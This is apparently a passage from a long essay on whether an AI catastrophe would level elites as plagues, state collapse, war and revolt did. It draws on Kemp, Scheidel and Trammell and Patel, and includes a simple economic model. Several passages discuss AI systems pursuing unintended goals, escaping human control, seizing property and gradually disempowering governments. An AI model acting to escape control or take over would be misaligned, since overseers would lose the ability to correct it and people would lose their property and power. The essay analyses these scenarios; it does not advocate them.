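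States seem to become more fragile during their first two centuries. Inequality could be the reason, since it takes time to build up and cannot rise forever in a poor society. But soil exhaustion, population growth and an expanding bureaucracy also take time, and the dataset cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations because it records only dates.

The dates cover very different events. Rome's change from a republic to an empire counts as an ending, and so does a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne, though the state carried on in both cases. Kemp acknowledges that separating real collapses from changes of ruler would make the data much more useful. He left out 30 societies, including the Maya and the Indus civilization, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states.

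A deeper problem is that inequality was high almost everywhere. The 28 pre-industrial societies that Milanovic and colleagues studied averaged 77 percent of the maximum inequality, a figure Kemp himself cites. If most agrarian states were that unequal for most of their history, they would also have been unequal just before they fell, whatever the cause. The selection problem applies here too, because finding inequality before each collapse means little without knowing how unequal the surviving states were at the same age.

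The closest thing to such a test is a study of settlements, which can outlive the states that rule them. Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) found in *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* that more unequal settlements lasted slightly longer than others in their region. They attribute this to size and complexity, which are associated with both inequality and persistence. They also measured how long each settlement survived after the date of its excavated houses, which comes closer to testing Kemp's theory. More unequal settlements survived for slightly less time after that date, but the relationship was almost flat.

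*Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* cites research that offers more support for Kemp's theory, finding that settlements were slightly shorter-lived where political leadership was more unequal. His theory is about power at least as much as wealth, and house sizes may miss much of the difference in power. A fair test would need measures of both for many states at regular intervals, including during stable centuries.

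Kemp is more hopeful than Scheidel about peaceful remedies. He writes that growing inequality may be "close to an iron law" but that reversing it is "surprisingly easy", above all through taxes. Ted Trainer, reviewing the book for Resilience (2026), calls this naive, because the people who would pay these taxes control the governments that would impose them. The history of top tax rates mostly supports Trainer, since it took the First World War to raise them much above 10 percent. Finland's farmers, however, overtook the average without heavy taxes on the nobles.

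## The argument that an AI catastrophe would bring down the powerful

Critics have long accused people who worry about an AI catastrophe of being too comfortable to notice the harm that AI already does. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, made an early version of this charge in 2016 in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She called fears of machines that outsmart humans a distraction from the sexism and racism in systems that employers and courts already used. In a passage that Boing Boing quotes, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate were "affluent white men", for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", but that "the threats are here" for people who already faced bias.

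In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) goes further, arguing that the field of AI safety protects a wealthy white elite in the name of humanity, because it decides "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the 2,182 it classed as safety, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. The method partly accounts for this result, because Silva put each paper in only one class and defined research on discrimination as ethics, not safety.

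Both charges are about who worries, while the argument from history is about who would be hurt. A rich person can worry most about a disaster that would mainly kill the poor. Crawford's version even grants that the rich have something to lose, and the Computer History Museum's *Panic and Privilege* makes this explicit by attributing the alarm to privileged men who had always been the smartest people around and felt threatened by AI. On this account, they would lose their position even if nobody died.

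The affluent and their allies are not the only people who worry. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong opponent of concentrated wealth, hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized him for it in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. *The AI Con* (2025), net.wars' review of their book on AI hype, describes their view that catastrophe warnings rely on "fake scenarios". If they are right, neither rich nor poor have much to fear from such a catastrophe, but their claim is about how likely it is, not whom it would harm.

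Silva quotes a common reply from Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, that other issues cease to matter once everyone is extinct. That reply does not apply if some people survive the catastrophe. Some survivors would still be richer than others, and discrimination could matter more if food and medicine ran short.

In this section, "the elite" means the very rich, including the owners of AI companies, and the people who run governments.

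### Whom experts consider vulnerable

The most direct evidence on who would be hurt goes against the argument from history. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts generally rated the vulnerability of AI users and the public at 4 or 5 and that of AI developers at 3 or 4. They mostly rated companies that supply computing power and data at 2.

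But these ratings cover 24 risks, including loss of privacy and discrimination, which harm people without causing a general disaster. The experts thought the suppliers of computing power were more exposed to a few risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous AI capabilities, which are also among the most likely causes of mass death. The developers' ratings reflected lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation, all of which depend on working courts and governments. The ratings are also for companies rather than their owners, who could die in a pandemic that left every server running.

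The experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no further precautions. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. The Black Death went far beyond that threshold, killing about half the people of Europe. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters who considered much larger disasters, with a threshold of 800 million deaths, gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a median expert estimate of 62 percent for a much lower threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. In these forecasts, the disasters most like the great levelers of the past are therefore the least likely.

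### Four AI catastrophes and their precedents

An independent UN scientific panel (2026) warned in July that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The kind of disaster that might follow matters a great deal to elites. The judgments in this table extrapolate from past shocks and are not forecasts.

| AI catastrophe | Past shock | How it would reach elites | Lives | Wealth | Position |
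|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | Black Death | Infection, then scarce labor | Some, probably at a lower rate than others | Small loss unless very many workers die | Mostly kept |
| Failure of essential systems | Fall of the palaces and of Rome | Owners cannot enforce their claims | Fewer at first | Heavy loss if the failure lasts | Lost if the state falls |
| Great-power war | World wars | Destruction, state control, taxes | Many in a nuclear war | Heavy loss in a nuclear war, otherwise uncertain | Lost by the defeated, perhaps by AI owners too |
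| Revolt against the owners of AI | Russian Revolution | Confiscation | Many among the most prominent | Nearly everything | Lost to new leaders |

**Pandemic.** In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median estimate among 46 experts on biology and biosecurity was a 0.3 percent yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test. If those yearly rates held for 25 years, the total chance would be 7 percent at the lower rate and 31 percent at the higher one. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that leading models now outperform human experts on a virology test. How much this raises the real risk is still very uncertain, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*,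 because anyone trying to make a biological weapon would also face practical obstacles.

An epidemic with 100,000 deaths would not reduce inequality. Covid-19 killed about 150 times as many people, and billionaires got richer. Labor would become scarce only if a disease killed a large share of the workforce and employers could not replace the dead with machines. The rich could isolate themselves, as English nobles did by moving to another manor, but only if someone detected the disease before it reached them. Any rich people who died would leave their fortunes to their heirs.

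A cyberattack or a malfunction in widely used AI could disable electricity, payments and communications at once. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the scientists whose report Inside Privacy summarizes want governments to strengthen critical infrastructure.

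Such a failure would hit the most vulnerable part of a modern fortune, its financial claims on other people, which someone has to record and a court has to enforce. Suppose an investor has $900 million in shares and deposits and $100 million in houses, farmland and gold. If the systems come back within a few months, the investor still has the shares and deposits, though they may be worth less. The stock exchanges in London and New York closed for months in 1914, and shareholders still owned their shares when trading resumed. But if the state collapses and nobody restores the records, the investor loses the $900 million and has to guard the rest. A reader commenting on an essay by the historian Peter Turchin pointed out that a billionaire with a bunker in New Zealand has to get there and then stop the servants from taking it over.

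The investor would probably live longer than most city dwellers, who would run out of food first, but this kind of leveling would leave nearly everyone worse off. It could also be harder to flee than earlier collapses, when some Roman nobles escaped to Constantinople and one of Barre's prime ministers settled in Virginia. In Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, Byron Gray, who has taught Kemp's book there, asks how far anyone can still withdraw from global connections.

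**Great-power war.** Without further precautions, the experts see a 21 percent chance that people using AI for weapons or cyberattacks will cause a catastrophe by 2030, and about a 17 percent chance that competition between AI developers or states will. War between great powers is only one way such a catastrophe could happen, so neither figure estimates the chance of that war.

In a long war without nuclear weapons, the danger to the rich would come mainly from their own governments. Scheve and Stasavage found that governments taxed the rich heavily when they also conscripted a large part of the population. A war fought by drones instead of conscripts might never create pressure for such taxes, and companies that sold AI to the military could make large profits. But wartime Japan capped dividends because it wanted the money for weapons, with little concern for equality. A government that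 depended on AI to win would have a similar reason to take control of AI companies. The owners might keep their shares but lose most of the income from them, along with all their power over the companies.

A nuclear war would destroy property and kill people in the cities where many of the rich live and work. Some leaders would have shelters, and some billionaires would already be far away, but even they might struggle to find food, because soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests.

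Peter Turchin, who uses historical data to study political instability, thinks AI could cause a revolt by putting educated people out of work. In an essay written after ChatGPT appeared, he compares workers with America's horses, whose number fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines replaced them. Horses had no power to resist, and workers without degrees have had only a little more. Turchin argues that popular discontent leads to revolution only if "counter-elites" organize it. These are people from the elite, or people who expected to join it.

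Turchin thinks AI threatens to create many ambitious, unemployed graduates because it can do the work of people with advanced degrees. He worries most about lawyers. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 in 2010. About a quarter of new law graduates earn around $190,000 and about half earn around $60,000, with hardly anyone in between, and many owe $160,000 or more. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 percent of legal work. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained as lawyers. He says that societies with too many ambitious graduates who can't find work have usually ended up with a revolution or a civil war.

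To judge that "usually," we would need to know how many societies had surplus graduates and stayed calm, and his essay does not give that number. Automating 44 percent of legal work would also not necessarily remove 44 percent of the jobs. Another reader objected that the United States has no large generation of angry young people and no shared vision of a better society to fight for. Turchin accepted the point about age but said other causes of instability matter more. The reader answered that Jack Goldstone, whose research Turchin relies on, later admitted understating the role of ideology in starting revolutions. Turchin himself points to the Progressive Era and the New Deal as times when Americans achieved reform peacefully.

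If a revolt succeeded, the owners of AI companies would be obvious targets, as Russia's bankers and industrialists were, but equality would not necessarily follow. Russian villagers could divide an estate because each household knew how to farm its part. Households could not split up a data center this way, so the rebels would have to run it themselves or hand it to the state. Whoever controlled it would be well placed to become the next elite. Turchin's counter-elites, who would start the revolt because they lacked good positions, would presumably want that control.

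### The comparison with Rome's senators

Some people in the technology industry expect AI to make the owners of capital permanently rich and everyone else permanently poor, and they advise their friends to make money while they can. Opponents of this advice have replied with an analogy to the Roman senators, who won their struggle with the people below them and disappeared anyway. The argument runs as follows:

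1. Rich Romans used slaves and loans to push small farmers off their land. Later emperors tied many tenants to the estates they worked, so that free citizens gradually became dependent peasants.
2. The senators did not control the soldiers who protected this order. Citizens had once defended Rome themselves, but power passed to professional armies, many of them recruited from outside the empire.
3. Military leaders eventually took the senators' place, and by the eighth century no senatorial class ruled anywhere in the former western empire.
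4. The owners of AI would need it to keep everyone else in check, as the senators had needed soldiers. AI could also overthrow them.
5. If people lose control of AI, money will be worthless. If they keep control, one small group may defeat the others and seize their wealth, since any rich rival is a threat to a new and insecure ruler.

On this view, money offers little safety in either case. The analogy is better on some points than on others.

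Roman peasants did lose freedom. A law of 332 let landlords chain tenants who planned to run away. But the emperors restricted tenants largely to secure tax revenue, so this was not simply a victory for the senators, and many peasants became freer after the western empire fell.

The soundest part of the argument is that the senators depended on soldiers. From the 260s, emperors stopped giving senators command of armies. Kemp said on the podcast The Great Simplification that taxes made it hard for farmers to raise large families, which left Rome reliant on German mercenaries.

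The claim that soldiers replaced the western Roman aristocracy is only partly true. The soldiers who deposed Italy's last emperor kept its senators in office, and Justinian's war later ruined those senators. In Africa, invaders took the estates. In southern Gaul, many aristocratic families kept their high status as bishops, and Kemp himself says an aristocrat there might have noticed little change except the tax collector's language.

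The timing also weakens the analogy as a warning. Roman senators were still immensely rich some 150 years after losing their commands, and in Italy they lasted more than a century beyond that. If today's rich declined as slowly, they would have little reason to worry for themselves or their grandchildren. AI may well change things faster, but the Roman case is not evidence that it will.

Whether AI would behave like the soldiers depends on whether it obeys its owner. Roman soldiers wanted pay and land, and they could sell their loyalty to another general. An AI system that reliably did what its owner wanted would be a safer guard than any army in history and would leave its owner more secure than any senator. But an AI system with goals of its own could be worse than a mutinous army. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave about a 17 percent chance that AI pursuing unintended goals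 will cause a catastrophe by 2030 without further precautions. That is high enough to worry an owner, but far too low to make an overthrow the expected outcome.

Most rich people also do not control any advanced AI. An heir to a supermarket fortune would depend on guards that belonged to someone else, so the heir resembles the senators more than the head of an AI company does. But even the company's head has no troops, and as long as AI cannot stop the police, a government can arrest the managers and take over the computers. In that case, the people most like Rome's generals would be officials, or whoever in the company could give the AI its orders.

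The warning about seizure rests on the example of Sulla, a general who won a civil war in 82 BC. He posted lists of his enemies, known as proscriptions, paid people to kill them and auctioned their property. A fortune could be dangerous to its owner. According to Plutarch, Quintus Aurelius, who had kept out of politics, found himself on a list and said that his estate was hunting him down.

But Sulla also made some people rich. Crassus, one of his officers, bought up the victims' property cheaply and became one of the wealthiest men in Rome. Sulla then roughly doubled the Senate and restored powers it had lost, so it came out stronger even though individual senators had died. In Russia after 2000, the state broke up the oil company of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had funded opposition parties, while many equally visible billionaires who stayed loyal kept their fortunes. Rulers in both cases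 chose their victims by loyalty as well as by wealth.

Even if every step of the argument held, it would show only that money is unreliable protection, not that the poor are safer. A small group that controlled AI and everything else would have a reason to rob its rich rivals, and no obvious reason to feed anyone it did not need.

### Kemp's two endings

Kemp thinks the most likely future is "self-termination", a collapse that societies bring on themselves. States and companies compete for weapons, resources and status, and choices that seem sensible for each of them lead to disaster for all. He said on The Great Simplification podcast that, over centuries, an arms race with ever more powerful weapons ends in nuclear war "or something worse". He lists AI among the technologies that could cause that worse outcome.

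He argues that small, like-minded elites make decisions badly and would make such a disaster more likely because they feel protected from it. If he is right, their belief that wealth will protect them could contribute to their ruin.

Kemp's own evidence leaves room to doubt that the disaster is certain. He points out that people in laboratory games usually avoid such traps once they can talk to each other. He argues that companies and states behave more ruthlessly than individuals, but he also describes rivals cooperating when it benefits them, as oil companies have done to block climate policy. Elites who can cooperate to protect their profits might also cooperate to avoid a war that could kill them.

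Kemp's second ending is the "Silicon Goliath", a society that avoids collapse but uses AI to control its people. It would have the same foundations as the first states. Rulers would collect data as their predecessors collected grain, and robots would give a small group the advantage that bronze weapons once gave. Mass surveillance would make escape as hard as deserts and rivers did in ancient Egypt. Kemp notes that about 45 countries are becoming more autocratic and only 18 more democratic.

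In this ending the powerful do not fall, although there may be fewer of them. Wismayer describes it as a future without democracy or freedom, and rich people outside the ruling group would live under the same surveillance as everyone else. This ending is in tension with Kemp's claim that inequality eventually destroys every such society. He can defend both ideas because he thinks many of the first states fell apart partly for lack of ways to control their citizens, a weakness that surveillance would remove. Robots might also keep firing on crowds when ordered to. The tsar lost power in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to do so.

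## Where the comparison between past shocks and AI fails

Most fallen elites, like the tsar, had depended on people who could stop working, paying or fighting for them. Advanced AI might do those people's jobs, and an elite that no longer needed workers or soldiers could survive shocks that ruined earlier elites.

The historical record alone can't show whether an AI catastrophe would level elites. Scientific American's *Is Nuclear War the Only Cure for Inequality?* quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark's complaint that Scheidel had found "descriptive regularities, not mechanisms". A regularity lasts only as long as whatever produces it, so we have to check separately whether each mechanism would still operate in an AI catastrophe. In this section, "the elite" means the owners of most capital (machines, buildings and companies) and the people who run governments.

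### Scarce workers and the robots that could replace them

Wages rose after the Black Death because nothing else could do the dead workers' jobs. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that AI could permanently end this kind of labor scarcity.

Trammell and Patel start from an economy in which capital and labor are complements, meaning that each makes the other more productive. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate hammers, each hammer earns less and the workers who use them earn more. They think this has limited inequality in the past, contrary to what Piketty assumed, and cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. But a robot that can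 do any job does not need a worker to operate it. Its owner could keep adding robots without driving down what each one earns, and nearly all income would eventually go to robot owners.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can switch between workers and machines. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Adding machines raises the share of income that goes to their owners if the elasticity is above 1, and lowers it if the elasticity is below 1.

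A simple model shows what this does to a plague. Let output *Y* depend on capital *K* and labor *L*:

Y = [0.5 × K^r + 0.5 × L^r]^(1/r)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − *r*). With *K* and *L* both equal to 1, output is 1, and workers and owners get half each. If each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, the wage is

w = 0.5 × (Y/L)^(1 − r)

If half the workers die and the machines survive, output falls to 0.67 with an elasticity of 0.5 (*r* = −1). The wage rises 78 percent, from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.67/0.5)², or 0.89.

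| Elasticity | Output | Wage of each survivor | Owners' total income | Labor's share (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33% | +78% | −56% | 67% |
| 1 | −29% | +41% | −29% | 50% |
| 2 | −27% | +21% | −15% | 41% |
| Perfect substitutes | −25% | no change | no change | 33% |

If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 2, labor's share of income falls because half as many people earn wages, but each survivor earns more and the owners earn less. If the number of machines stays the same, a plague raises wages unless machines are perfect substitutes for workers.

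The number of machines might not stay the same. "If there was a big plague you'd build more robots", Scheidel said in Quartz's *How to reduce inequality*, and he thought the result might be more inequality in the long run. Suppose the owners double their machines after the plague. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, their income falls from 0.22 to 0.16 and the wage rises to 1.28. With perfect substitutes, their income doubles to 1 and the wage stays at 0.5. Medieval landlords could not have responded this way because they could not make much more land.

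Machines also wear out or become outdated, unlike fields. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the specialized chips used for AI lose 30 percent of their value a year. Owners who stopped replacing such machines would have about half as much capital after two years. If half the workers had died, each survivor would then have as much capital to work with as before the plague, and wages would return to their old level. The owners would have less capital, but workers would keep their higher wages for only a few years, rather than for generations as in much of medieval Europe.

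If a disaster destroys half the machines and spares the people, wages fall by 56 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 15 percent at an elasticity of 2. Bombing or cyberattacks on data centers could therefore hurt workers badly in any economy where people still need the machines.

### How far AI can replace people

Trammell and Patel's newest national figure suggests that labor was still scarce in late 2025. In rich countries, owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 percent of income. Their share had recently reached as much as 44 percent in American business outside farming, though it was lower and steadier in the economy as a whole. By December 2026 those figures were a year out of date, and AI had improved a great deal. Income shares would also lag behind what machines can do, because firms must first buy the machines and reorganize their work.

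Forecasts are an even weaker guide. Trammell and Patel cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers put the full automation of human work just after 2100, with a 25 percent chance by 2058. AI has progressed rapidly in the three years since.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that labor's share of income will ever reach zero, an outcome he calls a "knife-edge". It would require either perfect substitution, where people have not even a relative advantage at any task, or capital that grows forever. Investors would keep adding machines only if each new one earned enough to cover wear, obsolescence and their impatience to spend the money. Albrecht suggests that AI hardware might depreciate by 30 percent a year and that impatience might add 3 percent, so a new machine would have to return at least 33 percent a year, however many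 machines already existed.

In the model above, with an elasticity of 2 and no plague, that threshold determines whether investors ever stop adding machines. The first extra machine returns 50 percent a year, and the return falls toward 25 percent as machines accumulate. If the threshold is 33 percent, investors stop when they have almost ten times the original capital. Wages have doubled by then, but owners receive 76 percent of income. If the threshold is 8 percent, investors never stop, and labor's share of income shrinks toward zero.

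Albrecht's objection is sound, but it gives only limited support to the idea that a plague would still reduce inequality. He accepts that the owners' share of income could reach 70 or 80 percent. A shortage of workers would still raise wages in such an economy, but wages would be a small part of all income, so the rise would barely change the overall distribution.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects people to go on preferring human company and things made by other people, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, so machines may remain imperfect substitutes for people. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he also describes this preference as the basis for communities that form around what a person creates. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation requires only that buyers accept the machine's version as a fairly close alternative, not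 that machines do every job. Thompson may be right about a prosperous society, but after a catastrophe people would spend most of what they had on food, fuel and medicine, and few would care whether a human had produced them.

### Whether the owners would keep their property

On Trammell and Patel's assumptions, full automation makes inequality extreme without any catastrophe. The Gini coefficient in the United States is about 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to 0.75. But people hold different mixes, and the Gini for shares in public companies is above 0.9. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 as an example of where the income Gini might settle. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect income inequality to keep rising if the rich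 also save more and earn better returns than others.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepts the argument's arithmetic but doubts its assumptions. He lists them in *Dos Capital*: people survive and prosper, they remain the main owners of capital, they can make sensible decisions among much more capable machines, and everyone respects their property however large it grows. He thinks several of these are unlikely to hold at the same time. If AI systems can own property, the best investments will go to them, and they may end up with nearly everything. They might even respect each other's property while taking people's. He points out that groups with great wealth and little power have often lost their wealth.

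Thompson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, comparing human property titles in such a world to a claim of ownership written in crayon and waved at the sea. He also quotes Oliver Habryka, who says that ownership has not survived changes of this size in the past. Thompson himself finds it odd to imagine that people would still control an AI with such abilities under the property law of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that the AI would escape human control.

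Nobody can test these predictions yet, but history supports Habryka. Russia's Land Decree and American emancipation each wiped out an enormous class of property within a few years. Who has most to fear also depends on whether property lasts. If it does, the rich can replace dead workers with machines, and a plague does little to reduce inequality. If AI systems take control of the property, its owners lose the most, but poorer people would not benefit because the assets would no longer be in human hands.

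Full automation would also make it harder for a ruined family to recover. The grandchildren of Chinese landlords and the sons of American planters climbed back with the help of attitudes, skills, relatives and useful marriages. Trammell and Patel expect the knowledge and culture that parents pass on to matter much less when income comes almost entirely from capital. A family that lost its fortune could not earn another by working. They expect the rich to respond with trusts that stop heirs from spending the money, much as Italian families used entail after the Black Death. Trusts would not help families whose property was seized, so those families might never return to the top.

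### Soldiers, citizens and automated force

Well before the present advances in AI, Scheidel doubted that his levelers would return. In an article quoted in Boing Boing's *Catastrophes are reliable levelers of inequality; inequality creates catastrophes*, he wrote that technology had made mass warfare obsolete, violent revolution had lost its appeal, and states had become more resilient. He told Quartz that a future war would be quick and high-tech, and could be very costly without reducing inequality the way the world wars did.

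Scheidel's most notorious sentence comes from the end of *The Great Leveler*: "Only all-out thermonuclear war might fundamentally reset the existing distribution of resources." Scientific American treated this as a choice between inequality and apocalypse and called such pessimism self-indulgent. Scheidel told Eaton that critics had taken the line out of context. He had been asking what kind of future war could reduce inequality, and he did not mean that people should wait for one. A nuclear war would lack the conscription and taxes of the world wars, so it would have to reduce inequality by destroying what the rich owned, along with much else.

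Parts of his forecast look weaker now. Scarola's *Income Inequality Is Likely Here to Stay* reports his prediction that another war would not put millions of people in trenches. Yet from 2022 Russia and Ukraine fought a long trench war with hundreds of thousands of soldiers on each side. By early 2025 Ukraine had about 880,000 people under arms, roughly 2 percent of its pre-war population, although drones were doing much of the killing. His forecast about inequality was more accurate. Ukraine raised its military levy on incomes from 1.5 to 5 percent, but at a flat rate, and the rich paid far less than the top rates of 1918. Foreign governments covered much of Ukraine's other spending.

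Armies may need fewer people in future. The economist Noah Smith argues that cheap guns gave ordinary people military power, because states needed large numbers of soldiers and rebels could easily arm themselves. He suggests in *The future of war is the future of society*, on his blog Noahpinion, that autonomous drones may one day be cheaper than infantry at any scale. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) warns governments against cutting troops too far in the hope that machines will replace them, because they could discover the consequences only once a war had begun. Ukraine's experience supports the warning for now. But in past mass wars the argument for taxing the rich rested on what conscripts had sacrificed, and it weakens as machines replace soldiers.

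The same change would affect revolts. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states treat their citizens tolerably well partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fill the army. Governments that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs obedient police, and so cannot badly mistreat the part of the population they come from.

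AI could remove governments' need for their people. If machines did most of the work, governments could live on taxes from AI companies. Automated surveillance might let them stop a protest before it grew, and automated weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. Kulveit and colleagues point out that past regimes that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed, because they still depended on people. They doubt that this limit would survive.

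The nearest existing parallel to a government that AI has freed from depending on its citizens is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income. It can ignore its citizens while it buys the loyalty of the army and the wealthy. The parallel is only partial, because these states still need human soldiers. Oil money did not save the shah of Iran in 1979 or Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011, since both relied on such soldiers. Automated force therefore seems to matter more to a ruler's survival than freedom from taxpayers.

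Trammell and Patel agree that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress. But they suggest that people no longer needed for production might still be able to threaten enough destruction to demand a share of the wealth, for instance by releasing an engineered virus. Jan Kulveit replied in a comment on their essay that a virus endangers people much more than it endangers a state that runs on machines. A government that feared such threats would also have a reason to want fewer people around. His reply is persuasive for a fully automated state, but human rulers could catch the virus too.

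None of this guarantees the safety of the rich. A ruler who can rely on machines does not need to buy the loyalty of businessmen or colonels. Kulveit and colleagues think even politicians could become figureheads if AI systems wrote the laws, gave the advice and acted too quickly for anyone to check. This could happen without any AI planning a takeover, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose to competitors that did not. The rich might keep growing richer for a while as they lost influence, so inequality among people would not fall.

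### Taxing and seizing capital

The world wars reduced inequality partly through taxes, and Trammell and Patel think AI could make taxing the rich easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to leave people a large share of their earnings to encourage hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

Capital can leave a country that raises taxes on it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but reinvests the returns from both countries in the one with the lower tax. At a return of 5 percent a year, the low-tax country has twice as much of the capital after about eight years. At 100 percent, which is conceivable if robots build robots, this happens within a year. Factories that need no workers could also operate almost anywhere, perhaps even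 at sea or in space.

Zvi replies that "'Capital' is not magic" and that powerful governments can stop it from leaving if they want to. Britain and France did roughly this during the world wars by making their citizens give up foreign securities. But those governments needed the money to survive, and most of their voters had relatives in the army.

Albrecht argues that workers would end up paying much of the tax even with closed borders. Savers who dislike the after-tax return can spend their money instead of investing it. With fewer machines to work with, people then produce less and earn less. This would take years, so the objection is much weaker for a single emergency levy on existing wealth like Japan's after 1945. It also doesn't apply if labor becomes worthless, because there are then no wages left to fall.

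### Why poverty would no longer force inequality down

In agrarian societies a collapse in income could reduce inequality by itself, but in rich countries nearly everyone's income is further above subsistence. If average income is 50 times subsistence, the formula of Milanovic and colleagues gives a maximum feasible Gini of 49/50, or 0.98. If a catastrophe cut average income by 90 percent, it would still be five times subsistence, and the maximum would be 0.8. That is far above the Gini of any country on record, so the survivors could become both much poorer and much more unequal.

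Irarrazaval (2026) applies the same reasoning to top income shares and finds that covering basic needs requires only about 4 percent of income in high-income countries, so the richest 1 percent could in principle take the other 96 percent. If income fell by 90 percent, basic needs would require 40 percent of what was left, and the rich could still take the remaining 60 percent.

These calculations assume that people can live on very little, which may not be true of city dwellers who depend on treated water, heating and medicine. *The Inequality Possibility Frontier* (2013), a later paper by Milanovic, allows the minimum income people need to rise with a country's average income. Suppose people in a wrecked but still urban country need three times bare subsistence, and average income is five times subsistence. The maximum Gini is then 1 − 3/5, or 0.4, and many countries would be close to it.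 The paper also finds that civil conflicts since 1960 have lasted longer and killed more people where inequality was closer to its maximum, so revolt might become a danger well before incomes fell far enough to force inequality down.

AI could weaken both of these limits. Milanovic and colleagues write that fear of rebellion and the cost of policing stop elites from taking the whole surplus. Automated force would reduce both. The maximum rests on the idea that a society cannot last if the rich take what everyone else needs to live. If machines did all the work, the elite's income would no longer depend on keeping other people alive. Milanovic and colleagues note that if subsistence is set at zero, the highest possible Gini is 1.

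The surplus that makes such inequality possible would also make it cheap to keep everyone alive. In a country where average income is 50 times subsistence, this would take 2 percent of total income. If income fell by 90 percent, it would take 20 percent. Zvi thinks a very small tax would be enough in a rich, automated future, but he regards any such payment as charity once the recipients have no bargaining power.

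### What makes today's rich more exposed

Earlier disasters usually left wealth safe in some part of the world, which is why rich people today spread their money across countries. This protects them well against a disaster in one place. Suppose a fortune is divided among five countries, and each has a one in ten chance of a collapse that wipes out the investment. The chance of losing everything is one in 100,000 if the collapses are independent, but one in ten if they would all come from a single event. An AI catastrophe could be closer to the second case, because companies and governments in many countries rely on the same few AI models, cloud providers and chip makers.

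A worldwide disaster can leave the rich unharmed, as Covid-19 did when banks stayed open and governments supported the markets. Whether the rich lose their wealth depends on whether institutions fail everywhere at the same time, leaving no foreign court or central bank to honor their claims.

Outsiders have also shaped what happened after past collapses. American officials broke up Japan's great fortunes, and refugees abroad sent money to Somalia. After a worldwide collapse, nobody could do either. Even in normal times, financial refuges last only as long as stronger governments allow them. In 2010 the United States passed a law that threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its tradition of banking secrecy. Ordinary people would also have fewer places to go. English peasants could move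 to another manor after 1348, but moving would not have helped them if every manor had failed.

The most important difference is probably the form that wealth now takes. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of household-held shares in public companies, and the next 9 percent owned 39 percent. The poorest half owned 1 percent, and held about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel treat this as a disadvantage, because an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. In a breakdown it could be an advantage, because a house still provides shelter when nobody can enforce a shareholder's rights.

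The newest fortunes may be the most fragile. Privately held firms owned 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and own 19 percent today. Much of their value lies in secret technology and expectations of growth, which outsiders find hard to judge even in good times. Roman senators lost their distant estates when nobody could collect the rent, but the fields still grew food for whoever held them. An AI company that lost its electricity, engineers or customers would leave much less of use to whoever took it over.

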